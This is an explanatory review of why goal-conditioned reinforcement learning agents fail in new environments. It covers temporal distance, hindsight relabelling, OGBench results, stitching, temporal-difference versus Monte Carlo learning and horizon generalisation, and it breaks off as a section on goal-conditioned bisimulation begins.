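# Why goal-conditioned reinforcement learning policies often fail in new environments, and the evidence on zero-shot transfer

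## Goal-conditioned agents, and what counts as a new environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment so as to collect as much reward as it can. In the most familiar cases, the agent learns one task, such as winning at Go. A goal-conditioned agent learns a family of tasks at once. It takes the goal as an extra input, such as a spot in a building or an arrangement of blocks on a table, and tries to achieve it. A single trained network can therefore serve every goal, and nobody has to design a separate reward for each.

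Goal-conditioned agents often learn to reach almost any goal in their training environment, then fail when somebody moves a wall, adds a room or swaps an object. How to interpret such a failure depends on what was new in the test and what the agent could find out about it.

### States, actions, rewards and goals

At each time step the environment is in a state s. For a dot in a maze, the state can be a pair of coordinates, while for a simulated four-legged robot it also includes the angles and speeds of the joints. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number called the reward. The function p is called the environment's dynamics, and the agent's rule for picking actions is called a policy, written π(a | s). This setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on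 the current state and action.

Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and the return is the weighted sum of all future rewards. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in that state. An agent with an accurate Q can act well by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Researchers call methods model-free if they choose actions this way, without searching over predicted futures.

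A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal g as input as well as the state s. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem of reaching any state from any other back to Leslie Pack Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) adds the goal to the value function as well. Its network V(s, g; θ), with weights θ, estimates the long-term reward from state s when the goal is g. Schaul and colleagues trained the network using one learned vector for the state and another for the goal, and it generalised to goals it had not met in training. However, the environment is not an input to the network, so anything the weights encode about walls reflects where the walls were during training.

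A goal can specify only part of a state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) pairs each goal with a test that a state either passes or fails. The test can require one exact state, or only that the agent's x coordinate has a particular value.

### Value as distance

Take an environment with no randomness, and let the agent earn a reward of 1 on arriving at the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 until then. Write d(s, g) for the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from s to g. At the goal itself the value is 1. From anywhere else the agent takes a step, which costs it a factor of γ, and carries on from wherever it lands. So the best achievable value satisfies

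V\*(s, g) = γ · max over a of V\*(s′, g),

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. The temporal distance obeys a matching rule, d(s, g) = 1 + min over a of d(s′, g). Now work outwards from the goal, where d = 0 and V\* = 1. States one step away have value γ, states two steps away have value γ², and in general

V\*(s, g) = γ^d(s, g).

A goal that the agent cannot reach has infinite distance and value 0. The other common convention gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal and drops the discount, so V\*(s, g) = −d(s, g), as Park and colleagues note. Both conventions rank states identically. In both, learning the value of every goal amounts to learning the travel time between every pair of states, and travel times depend on where the walls are. Two cells on either side of a wall can be adjacent on the floor plan but forty steps apart in d. Removing the wall changes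 the correct value for that pair and for every other pair whose best route now runs through the gap.

The formula also shows why distant goals are hard even when nothing has changed. With γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of about 0.00004, and a step in the right direction improves this by one per cent of itself. A small error in the network is enough to point the agent the wrong way. (With randomness in the environment, the value becomes an average of γ^T over the possible arrival times T, and the neat link to the shortest path breaks.)

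### How these agents learn

An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal receives no reward at first, because it almost never gets there. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the string matches a random target. At n = 40 there are about a trillion possible strings, so an untrained agent will in practice never reach the target, and every reward it receives will be −1.

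Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, lets the agent learn from failed episodes. The agent runs an episode aiming at g and stores every step along with that goal. It then picks a state it reached, in the simplest version the last one, treats it as the original goal, recomputes the rewards, and stores the same steps again with the new goal. An episode that failed to reach g becomes an example of how to reach a different state. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the bit puzzle only up to n = 13 without relabelling and up to n = 50 with it. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the agent took for some other purpose.

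Andrychowicz and colleagues explain that relabelling is legitimate because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds. A recorded step therefore stays accurate under a different goal, though not necessarily under a different layout. For example, a step recorded through an open doorway is no longer accurate once someone bricks up the doorway. Relabelling supplies a huge number of practice goals without new data, but it adds no new layouts. This is probably a large part of why these agents cope so much better with unfamiliar goals than with unfamiliar mazes.

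Much recent work also trains agents offline, on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories with no rewards attached. The agent draws its goals from the recordings by relabelling and does not act until the test. It tends to overrate actions that the recordings do not contain, and it has no chance to try them, a problem that Jeen (2024) describes in detail in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. The recordings' coverage can matter more than the skill they show. On the simplest pick-and-place task in their benchmark, Park and colleagues recorded an expert with varying amounts of random noise in its movements. Agents that learned from suitably noisy recordings succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those that learned from the noiseless expert.

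Some agents use two policies. The high-level policy takes the current state and the final goal and outputs a subgoal k steps ahead, and the low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. The low-level policy then handles only nearby targets, for which values differ noticeably from one state to the next, and the high-level policy compares states many steps apart.

The methods in the following table recur throughout the literature on this problem.

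| Method | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| GCBC (goal-conditioned behavioural cloning) | Copies the recorded action, treating a later state of the same trajectory as the goal |
| GCIQL (goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning) | Estimates the best achievable value from the recordings, with a lopsided regression that leans towards the better outcomes |
| HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) | Learns one value function and derives a high-level and a low-level policy from it |
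| CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) | Learns to tell states that really followed an action from random ones, and so how likely the recorded behaviour was to reach each goal |
| QRL (quasimetric reinforcement learning) | Learns temporal distance with a network that obeys the triangle inequality by construction but allows the way back to be longer than the way there |
| HILP (Hilbert representations) | Places states in a vector space so that straight-line distance stands for temporal distance |

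HIQL's value function comes from a simplified relative of GCIQL, called GCIVL, that drops the action and learns V alone.

### What OGBench tests

Park and colleagues built the OGBench benchmark to compare such methods, and it includes reference implementations of every method in the table except HILP. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. In the maze tasks, the agent steers a point, a four-legged "Ant" or a humanoid with 21 controllable joints through mazes of three sizes, plus one maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm stacks cubes, operates a drawer and a window with locks, or presses buttons to solve a Lights Out puzzle with up to 2^24 configurations. OGBench also includes a drawing task.

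The maze recordings come in three styles. "Navigate" data contains long, purposeful trips. "Stitch" data contains trips of at most four cells, so the agent has to combine up to eight of them to complete a test journey. "Explore" data is close to random wandering. Each test uses five fixed start-goal pairs, varied slightly from run to run, and the score is the share of runs that succeed.

The scores partly support the claim that these agents can reach almost any goal in the environment they were trained in. In the medium Ant maze with navigate data, HIQL succeeds 96 per cent of the time and CRL 95 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for GCBC, which simply imitates the actions in the data. With the humanoid in the giant maze, no method succeeds more than 12 per cent of the time.

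Testing agents on five goals instead of one affects how they rank. On the older D4RL benchmark, which scores the large Ant maze by a single start and goal, GCIQL beat QRL by 64 per cent to 37 on one of the two datasets. On OGBench's five goals in the same maze, QRL won by 75 per cent to 34. The training data also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal, but a ranking that changes this easily is a poor guide to how well an agent can navigate even one maze.

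OGBench tests agents in the same mazes where their training data was recorded. Park and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations, noting that the dynamics stay the same between training and evaluation and that no task specifically tests entirely new objects. A high score is evidence of how well an agent handles goals, combinations of routes and distances within a familiar environment. Researchers still rely on the benchmark heavily. All the experiments in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) use OGBench, in even narrower variants where each task has one fixed goal and an ordinary reward-maximising agent trained for it.

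### Contexts and zero-shot transfer

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) represents a collection of environments as a contextual Markov decision process. This adds to the state a context c, which stays fixed during an episode and may differ between episodes. The context can determine the starting states, the dynamics, the rewards and what the agent observes. In a maze, for example, it can specify the layout, the friction of the floor or the colour of the walls. Temporal distance, written d_c(s, g), then depends on the context, as does everything computed from that distance.

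To measure zero-shot transfer, an experimenter picks a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. The agent trains only on C_train, and its score is its average return on C_test with no further training. In Procgen, a suite of video games with program-generated levels, agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and are tested on the full range of levels the program can produce. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the training score minus the test score. A small gap does not by itself show that an agent generalises well, because an agent that acts at random in both sets has a gap of about zero.

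A goal is also fixed during an episode, and Kirk and colleagues count it as part of the context c. In their example of a self-driving car, c includes the destination along with the weather and the road surface. For goal-conditioned agents, it is clearer to keep the goal g separate, because the agent always receives g and may never receive the rest of c.

A three-by-three grid can show most of what can happen. The left and right columns are separate rooms, and the middle column is a wall with one door, D, which is at the top in layout A and at the bottom in layout B. The agent starts at S and has to reach G.

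```
Layout A     Layout B

. D .        . # .
. # .        . # .
S # G        S D G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall uses a step and leaves it where it was. In layout A, the shortest route is up, up, right, right, down, down, which takes 6 steps. In layout B, it is right, right. With γ = 0.9, the same goal from the same start has a value of 0.53 in A and 0.81 in B.

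If an agent trains in A and is tested in B, C_train contains a single context, as when an agent learns in one maze and then faces another. This is an extreme case. Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark with purely program-generated levels that trains on just one of them, and suggest that the difficulty puts people off. They also point out that the formalism doesn't guarantee that transfer is possible. It is easy to construct collections of environments in which experience of some is useless in the others, so any success must rest on an assumption, stated or not, about what the environments share.

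The distance between the training and test contexts also matters. Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, then tested them at 1.0 times, which is between the training values, and at 2.0 times, which is outside them. When several factors vary, an intermediate case is a new combination of familiar values. For example, an agent trained on top doors in grey walls and bottom doors in blue walls might be tested on a top door in a blue wall.

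### Kinds of novelty

The word "generalisation" covers all of the following. In every example the agent has trained in layout A.

| What is new | What changes | Example in the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A state that never served as a goal in training now does | The middle cell of the right room was never a goal, and now it is |
| Start and goal pair | Both are familiar, but no training trajectory joined them | Some recordings end at the door and others begin there; the test runs from room to room |
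| Length of journey | The goal is further away than any in training | Training goals were at most 3 steps away; this one is 6 |
| Appearance | The same states look different | The walls turn from grey to blue |
| Layout | Which places connect to which | The door moves to the bottom |
| Dynamics | What an action does, everywhere | Every move now fails one time in five |
| Type of task | Success is no longer a matter of arriving somewhere | The agent earns reward for every step it spends near the door |

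In the top three rows, the environment doesn't change, so the distances d(s, g) stay the same and the recordings may in principle contain all the agent needs. Researchers call it stitching when an agent joins parts of different trajectories to reach a goal from a start never paired with it in training. A change of appearance also leaves the distances the same, but the agent may no longer recognise the states. The distances become wrong only when the layout or the dynamics change.

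Jeen draws a coarser distinction, between a new task and new dynamics, using the example of a smart thermostat. An agent that learned to hold a flat at 22°C faces a new task if it must now hold the flat at 18°C, and new dynamics if it must hold 22°C in an office block with different building physics. Most of the work on goal-conditioned agents concerns new tasks. Moving from simulation to reality changes the dynamics, but a policy can still transfer successfully. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up and move a box, and the policy worked on the physical arm without further training. They had deliberately limited the policy's inputs to make the transfer easier.

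A moved wall is hard to place on either side of this line. Kirk and colleagues sort variation by the part of the decision process it changes. Of the 55 benchmark environments in their survey, 42 vary the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, with many varying several at once. In these terms, a moved wall can change either the state or the dynamics, depending on what the agent can see. If the state includes a map of the walls, the same rule, that a move succeeds unless a wall is in the way, holds in every maze, and a new maze is only a new starting state. If the state consists only of the agent's coordinates, moving the door changes p(s′ | s, a), because a step to the right from the bottom-left cell used to fail and now succeeds.

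Real tests also tend to combine changes from several rows of the table. A new maze brings new pairs of start and goal, often longer journeys, and sometimes new scenery, so a poor score alone doesn't show that the new walls caused the failure. The two-room grid has fewer of these confounding changes. Going from A to B keeps the start, the goal and the look of the place the same and shortens the journey from 6 steps to 2, so distance can't explain a failure in B.

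### What the agent learns about the new layout

Suppose the agent sees only its own position and the goal. After training in A, it goes up twice, then right. In B, it goes up twice, then keeps trying to move right into a wall until time runs out. The goal is two steps from where the agent started.

Training in both layouts would not help an agent of this type, because no deterministic, memoryless policy that sees only positions can reach the goal in both. For a given goal, such a policy always takes the same action in the bottom-left cell. If that action is "right", the agent in layout A hits the wall, stays in the same cell, and repeats the move forever. If it is any other action, the agent in layout B never gets through the door, because the only way into it from the left room is a step right from that cell. More data or a larger network would not change this. This result holds only for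 policies that are both deterministic and memoryless. A policy that chose its moves partly at random would eventually get through, but it would take extra steps.

A picture of the layout removes the obstacle, provided the agent has learned to use it. The agent can then see where the door is and take 6 steps in A and 2 in B. But an agent trained only in A has always seen the door in the same place, so it has had no reason to learn to use that part of the picture. Park and colleagues colour the floors of their image-based mazes so that the agent can work out its location from a 64×64-pixel picture. A network can do well in such a maze by using the picture only to work out its coordinates. An experiment in one layout therefore cannot show whether an agent uses the information it has about the layout.

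An agent might instead receive a sample of states from the new layout, such as a list of cells that somebody has visited. The agent can tell that the layout is B if the list includes the bottom cell of the middle column, but a list of cells only from the two rooms doesn't help. Kirk and colleagues rule out any data from the test environments, so a method that relies on such a sample is zero-shot only in the weaker sense that nobody retrains it. Jeen describes agents that similarly infer a new type of task from a small number of states labelled with their rewards, then act on it without retraining.

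Otherwise, the agent has to work out which environment it is in from a short history of the episode. Kirk and colleagues allow this, since their policy can depend on everything it has observed and done in the episode so far. In the grid, an agent with memory can try right first. If it moves, the door is at the bottom and it arrives after 2 steps. If it stays put, the door must be at the top, and it goes the long way round for a total of 7 steps, one more than if it had known where the door was. The same approach works for dynamics. Jeen describes a policy that estimates hidden physical properties from its recent transitions and adapts as long as the estimate settles before the episode ends.

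An agent could learn the rule "try right, and if nothing happens go up" by training in both layouts, or a designer could build it in. An agent that trains only in A will not learn the rule, even with a memory, because the trial step to the right is always wasted in A, and training for reward removes wasted steps.

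## New start and goal pairs and longer journeys in a known environment

Agents often fail even when the walls have not moved and the training data contains every step of the journey. The goal may be new, the start and goal may never have been paired in training, or the journey may be longer than any in training.

### New goals

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested offline agents on goals missing from their recordings, using a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. In one group of tasks, the recordings show the arm pushing a box around the right half of a table, and the test also uses the left half. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the nine tasks that matched the recordings and 22 per cent on the 17 that did not.

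Their own method, GOAT, also copies recorded actions but gives them unequal weight. It gives an action more weight if a learned value function rates it above what the agent would normally achieve from that state, and it drops the worst-rated actions. It also gives more weight to a pair of state and goal if several value networks produce differing estimates for it, because such pairs tend to be rare in the data. The best version of GOAT succeeded 71 per cent of the time on the 17 unfamiliar tasks, compared with 62 per cent for WGCSL, the earlier method it builds on. When Yang and colleagues added the components one at a time, hindsight relabelling raised cloning's success rate from 22 to 29 per cent, and weighting the actions by their estimated value raised it to 53 per cent, the largest gain from any component.

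Many offline algorithms avoid overestimating actions by lowering the estimated value of any that are missing from the training data. This pessimism seems to make new goals harder to reach. Conservative Q-learning, which uses this approach, scored 47 per cent on the unfamiliar tasks. In a simpler test, a point moved freely on a plane, and the training goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle. When the training data was clean, the pessimistic agent's paths stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half.

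On an empty plane, the right action is always to head straight for the goal, so an agent that has learned this rule can extrapolate to any goal. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an agent falls short of the ideal policy on new state-goal pairs. The bound grows with the agent's copying error, the gap between the weighted data and ideal behaviour, and the difference between the training and test pairs. It assumes that the best action for a given state and goal is the same in training and in the test. This holds for a new goal on the same table, but not when the door moves in the two-room grid, because the best action at S for the goal G then changes from "up" to "right".

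### Why imitation does not stitch

Suppose now that the start and the goal are both familiar, but no trajectory ever joined them. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give an exact definition of the stitching that this requires. Several collectors made the recordings, each following its own policy β_h, where h is a label for the collector that the recordings do not include. Now pool the recordings and copy whatever action they show in each state, no matter who took it. The resulting policy is

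β(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) β_h(a | s),

where p(h | s) is the probability that a recorded visit to s came from collector h.

A training pair is a state together with a later state that the same collector reached from it. A test pair is a state together with a later state that the pooled policy β can reach, perhaps by following one collector for part of the way and another for the rest. Combinatorial generalisation, the formal name Ghugare and colleagues use for stitching, is the success rate on test pairs minus the success rate on training pairs. An agent that stitches well scores close to zero. (So does one that fails at everything, so the training score still matters.)

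The two sets of pairs differ in which states follow which. They are easy to confuse because the pooled policy visits each state exactly as often as the collectors did combined. In layout A of the two-room grid, suppose one collector always walks from S to the door D and stops, while another always starts at D and walks to G. The pooled policy walks from S to G, but no recording from either collector will contain that whole route, however many they make.

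Goal-conditioned cloning trains on triples (s, a, g), where g is a later state in the trajectory that contains s and a. In the example, every triple with a state in the left room has a goal in the left room or at the door. The training objective therefore does not constrain the network's output at S when the goal is G. The network may happen to output "up", but the usual guarantees of supervised learning do not apply, because they cover only new examples from the training distribution.

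Ghugare and colleagues checked this in mazes by confining each collector to one region and testing with the start and goal in different regions. They had to record new data because most test pairs in the older D4RL benchmark's maze data already occurred together in training. Two imitation methods, one using the transformer architecture behind language models, struggled on the new pairs. Ten times as much data barely helped the transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

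### Temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning

An agent that learns values may be able to stitch, and the standard view is that this depends on how it computes its training targets. In Monte Carlo learning, the target for Q(s, a, g) is the return that actually followed in the recorded episode. In temporal-difference learning, the target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′, g),

the next reward plus the discounted value that the network itself currently assigns to the next state and action.

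In the second collector's trips, G is three steps from the door D, so with γ = 0.9 both methods can learn a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at D. No trip from S reached G, so the Monte Carlo target at S is 0. A temporal-difference learner can also train on the first collector's steps with G as the goal. The step into D then leads to a state worth 0.73, the step before it to a state worth 0.66, and so on back to S, which gets its correct value of 0.53.

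This works because the two trajectories share the state D. In most realistic tasks, two trajectories never pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path hardly ever does. For values to pass between trajectories that share no state, the network has to treat nearby states as similar. But then a Monte Carlo learner might be able to stitch too. To test this, Bortkiewicz and colleagues separated three cases.

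| Case | What the training data contains | What the test asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stitching | Complete trips from starts to goals | Another trip of the same kind, between a pair held out of training |
| Exact stitching | Trips from s to w and trips from w to g | A trip from s to g |
| Generalised stitching | Trips that leave s and trips that arrive at g, with no waypoint in common | A trip from s to g |

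Their test environment is a grid without inner walls in which the agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. The agent never gets stuck, because it can always pick a box up again. The agents learned online, from 500 million steps of their own experience.

The experiment on exact stitching used a 6×6 board divided into quarters. In training, the agent had to move all the boxes from one quarter to a neighbouring one. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by making two familiar moves in a row. With a single box, a deep Q-network (DQN) with temporal-difference targets scored almost perfectly in both training and test. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) and C-learning, did much worse in the test than in training. DQN's test score also fell as the number of boxes grew, reaching 0 per cent with four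 boxes.

That zero is hard to interpret because the test changes more than the pairing of start and goal. An agent may carry one box to the final quarter while the others are still in the halfway quarter, or take one straight across the diagonal. Both spread the boxes over the board in an arrangement that never occurred in training, so the agent faces an unfamiliar state as well as an unfamiliar pair. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test open if efficient solutions are likely to pass through states missing from the training data, and closed if every solution can keep to familiar states. When they watched the failures, they found that unfamiliar states caused more of them as the number of boxes increased.

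Their closed test uses a 5×5 board. In training, some of the boxes are already on their targets and the agent has to place the rest, while in the test it has to place all of them. The Monte Carlo methods did far better here. CRL trained to move only three of four boxes still performed well when it had to move all four. In a comparison with two boxes to move in training and three in the test, CRL had a fairly small gap between training and test performance, as did C-learning with either temporal-difference or Monte Carlo targets. DQN had almost no gap with temporal-difference targets but did badly with Monte Carlo targets, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute to poor exploration.

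These results count against the view that only temporal-difference learning can stitch, though the closed test may be somewhat easier than it looks. An exploring agent can pick up the box that is already in place. Later states of that episode can then serve as goals that require moving every box, which gives the agent some direct practice at the task that training is supposed to leave out.

When Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged the value network from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024, test scores rose for both kinds of learning and the gap to training scores shrank. These changes were larger than the difference between the two kinds of learning. They conclude that scale may explain much of the benefit usually credited to temporal-difference learning. However, they ran this comparison only in the closed test, so it is unclear whether a larger network would have helped DQN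 succeed on the diagonal task with four boxes. Ghugare and colleagues found no benefit from extra layers. Their agents imitated a fixed set of recordings and learned no values, so a larger network could not supply the start and goal pairs missing from those recordings.

### Longer journeys and the doubling argument

Stitching usually makes a journey longer, and longer journeys are harder in themselves because the value of a distant goal hardly differs from one state to the next. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent that has mastered nearby goals will also succeed at distant ones, an ability they call horizon generalisation.

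Their answer relies on a quasimetric, which is a function d with three properties. The distance from a state to itself is 0, every other distance is positive, and for any three states

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

This last property is the triangle inequality. It holds because a route from s to g through w is still a route from s to g, so it can't be shorter than the best one. Temporal distance is a quasimetric, which, unlike an ordinary metric, need not be symmetric. An agent may drop off a ledge in one step but need twenty to climb back.

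Now choose a waypoint w on a shortest route from s to g, so that the two sides of the inequality are equal. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether somebody gives it the final goal or the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

A planner that breaks the journey into pieces would then be no help, because the policy already acts as though it had one.

The induction starts with a policy that acts optimally whenever the goal is at most 4 steps away. If the goal is 8 steps away, a waypoint halfway along a shortest route is 4 steps from the agent. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, and that action is optimal by assumption. After the step, 7 steps remain, and the same argument applies with a new waypoint until the goal is within 4 steps. The policy therefore solves all goals up to 8 steps away. Repeating the argument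 with 8 in place of 4 extends the distance to 16, then 32, and eventually to every goal the agent can reach. The argument fails without planning invariance, and Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is perfect up to some distance and wrong one step beyond it.

The proof's weakness is that it assumes the distance is already correct for far pairs of states, and does not explain how an agent could get those distances right after learning only the near ones. The theorem is about a policy that picks whichever action minimises the "successor distance" to the goal. Myers and colleagues define this distance as a minimum over all policies, for all pairs of states, near or far. In an environment without randomness, it equals the temporal distance multiplied by log(1/γ). An agent that minimises the correct distance to a far goal will therefore get there by a shortest route, whether or not it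 was first tested on near goals.

The triangle inequality can't do this alone. If the true temporal distance is capped at 4, so that every pair further apart than 4 steps counts as 4 apart, it still obeys the triangle inequality and is correct for every near pair. But when the goal is 8 steps away, every neighbouring state looks equally far from it, so the agent has no reason to prefer any direction. The learner also has to push the far distances up. If it fixes the near distances at their true values and makes all the others as large as the triangle inequality permits, each far distance becomes the length of the shortest chain of near steps, which is the true distance.

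Myers and colleagues did something similar in their first experiment. They recorded 3,000 trajectories of 50 steps from a random policy in a small maze. These trajectories connected only 14 per cent of all start and goal pairs. An agent that followed the average travel times in the recordings did much worse on distant goals than on near ones. They then repeatedly replaced each travel time d(s, g) with the smallest value of d(s, w) + d(w, g) over all states w until nothing changed. After that, success hardly fell with distance. They note that this procedure is nearly the same as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths.

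The induction also requires the policy to be right about nearby goals everywhere. Myers and colleagues stress this condition and exclude states that the agent has never seen, so the theorem does not cover new layouts. In layout B of the two-room grid, the bottom cell of the middle column is one step from S, but an agent trained in layout A has only ever found a wall there. The agent is therefore wrong about a goal one step away, which breaks the base case of the induction, and that cell is on the only route to G.

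### How far the doubling gets in practice

Real agents make errors, and the errors compound. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. They also define an agent's reach as the sum of its success rates over all distances, counted in units of the distance it has mastered. In the worst case,

reach = 1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

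Each term covers twice as many distances as the one before, at η times the success rate, so the sum is finite when η is below 0.5 and infinite otherwise. An agent with infinite reach can still fail often. If it is perfect at 4 steps and has η = 0.5, it succeeds one time in eight at 32 steps. With η = 0.8, it succeeds about half the time.

In the small maze, with neural networks in place of a table, CRL with an ordinary straight-line distance between learned vectors had a measured η of about 0.5, and CMD, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network, had about 0.8. Methods with a higher η also gained less from an added planner, as the theory suggests. The exception was a random policy, which is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores goals, but performs poorly even on nearby ones.

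They also trained simulated Ants on goals at most 10 metres away and tested them on more distant goals. Some success carried over to longer distances, but no method came close to keeping all of it. How much carried over depended on both the learning algorithm and the form of the distance network. In a winding Ant maze and with a humanoid, the quasimetric method again kept more of its success than CRL as distances doubled.

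Bortkiewicz and colleagues found the opposite in their box-moving task. With three boxes, on both 5×5 and 6×6 boards, CMD learned more slowly than CRL, succeeded less often and had a wider gap between training and test. They suggest that a quasimetric adds needless complexity when every journey takes as long in one direction as in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small maze used by Myers and colleagues is symmetric in the same way, and CMD did best there. The two tests also differ in that a longer walk down a corridor repeats steps the agent already knows, while an extra box gives it something more to track. The triangle inequality doesn't directly help the agent judge how far apart two arrangements of boxes are.

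### Goals from other trajectories

Imitation fails to stitch, but it remains attractive because it is simple and stable to train. It fails because training goals come from the same trajectory as the state, so one remedy is to supply goals from other trajectories. To do this, Ghugare and colleagues first group all recorded states into clusters. They then take a recorded state, action and goal, pick another state w from the goal's cluster, and replace the goal with a state that comes later in w's trajectory. In the two-room example, a trip from S that ends at the door would get G as a goal, because another recording passes through the door and continues to G.

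This improved one of Ghugare and colleagues' two imitation methods in five of six mazes, and across all their tasks it raised success by up to a factor of 2.5. It needs a reliable way to tell which states are close together. They mostly used straight-line distance, which can put two points on opposite sides of a thin wall in the same cluster. The recorded action may then not lead to the new goal.

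Another approach keeps the same goals but changes how the network represents them. If the representation of G resembles that of the door, a policy that can reach the door from S should set off in the right direction when its goal is G. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective called BYOL-γ to encourage this similarity. The network uses its encoding of the current state to predict its encoding of a later state, chosen at a random distance along the same trajectory. This does not involve temporal-difference learning. Because the network predicts only within a trajectory, its representations of states from different trajectories become similar only indirectly, through those states leading to similar places.

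They tested it mainly on OGBench's stitch data.

| Task | Plain cloning | With BYOL-γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, medium maze | 45% | 58% |
| Ant, large maze | 3% | 19% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29% | 51% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6% | 13% |
| Ant, medium maze, from images | 67% | 68% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 24% | 26% |

Averaged over all eight tasks, success rose from 26 to 35 per cent. The comparison slightly favours BYOL-γ, because Lawson and colleagues tuned the weight of the extra objective separately for each environment and reported the best result. Predicting only the next state brought no gain on average, so the agent evidently has to learn about longer stretches of time. When the researchers gradually moved the goals further from the start, success dropped once the distance exceeded four cells, the length of the longest training trips. It dropped more slowly with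 BYOL-γ than with the alternatives, but no method reached the most distant goals in the giant maze.

The largest gains so far come from generating the missing goals with a model. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, train a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a sample of where the agent might be at some random later time. Nearer times are more likely, with probabilities that shrink by a factor of γ per step. The model, M, jumps directly to the later state without simulating the steps in between. It learns from a temporal-difference rule,

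M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) p(· | s, a) + γ E[M(· | s′, a′)],

where E stands for the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. With probability 1 − γ the later state is simply the next one, and otherwise it is a sample of what can follow from there. If other recordings pass close to s′, the places they went become possible futures for s too. The policy then learns by cloning as usual, except that half of its goals are samples from the model. Lawson and colleagues call the method TD-Aug.

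In four OGBench mazes where the agent steers a point, average success rose from 31 per cent with cloning alone to 79 per cent. The variants tested give a more direct comparison of temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning than the box experiments do, because the variants differ only in how the model is trained and how long its jumps are.

| Source of the extra goals | Average success, point mazes |
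| --- | --- |
| None | 31% |
| Model trained on real later states only (Monte Carlo) | 37% |
| Model trained with one-step temporal-difference targets only | 45% |
| Clusters, as in Ghugare and colleagues | 50% |
| Model trained on both (TD-Aug) | 79% |

The Monte Carlo model accurately reproduces the short trips in the recordings but never joins them together. The model with one-step targets joins them, but it builds each estimate on an earlier one, and its samples become blurred over long horizons. TD-Aug takes a real later state from the recording and continues from there with the model's own estimate, so it chains fewer estimates together. Temporal-difference learning seems to matter for this kind of agent, at least, in contrast to what Bortkiewicz and colleagues found for large value networks that learn online.

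QRL, which learns a quasimetric, came closest among the older methods. It averaged 58 per cent and matched TD-Aug's 54 per cent in the giant maze. A score of 2 per cent in the maze with random teleporters, where TD-Aug reached 66 per cent, lowered QRL's average. A single shortest-path length describes travel in that maze poorly.

The advantage is smaller when the agent works from images. Across two visual Ant mazes, TD-Aug raised success to 56 per cent from the 29 per cent achieved by a version of cloning that first compresses the images, but ordinary cloning reached 45 per cent. CRL also reached 56 per cent, and HIQL, which generates its own subgoals, reached 69 per cent.

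For robot manipulation, Lawson and colleagues made recordings that each show one short action, such as moving a single cube or pressing a button, and tested the agents on tasks that require several. Cloning succeeded 13 per cent of the time, TD-Aug 52 per cent, and HIQL, which had led in the visual mazes, 2 per cent. Cloning reached 44 per cent when trained on OGBench's original recordings, in which each trajectory contains several actions in a row.

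## How learned distances and goal representations become tied to one layout

When somebody moves a wall, an agent that stitches perfectly can still fail, because the travel times it has learned are no longer true. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, trace such failures to the way the agent represents states. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

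1. The value of a goal depends on its temporal distance from the agent.
2. Temporal distance depends on the whole layout.
3. An embedding (a function that turns each state into a vector) stores the layout if its training makes it match temporal distances.
4. A policy that learns from the embedding inherits the layout.

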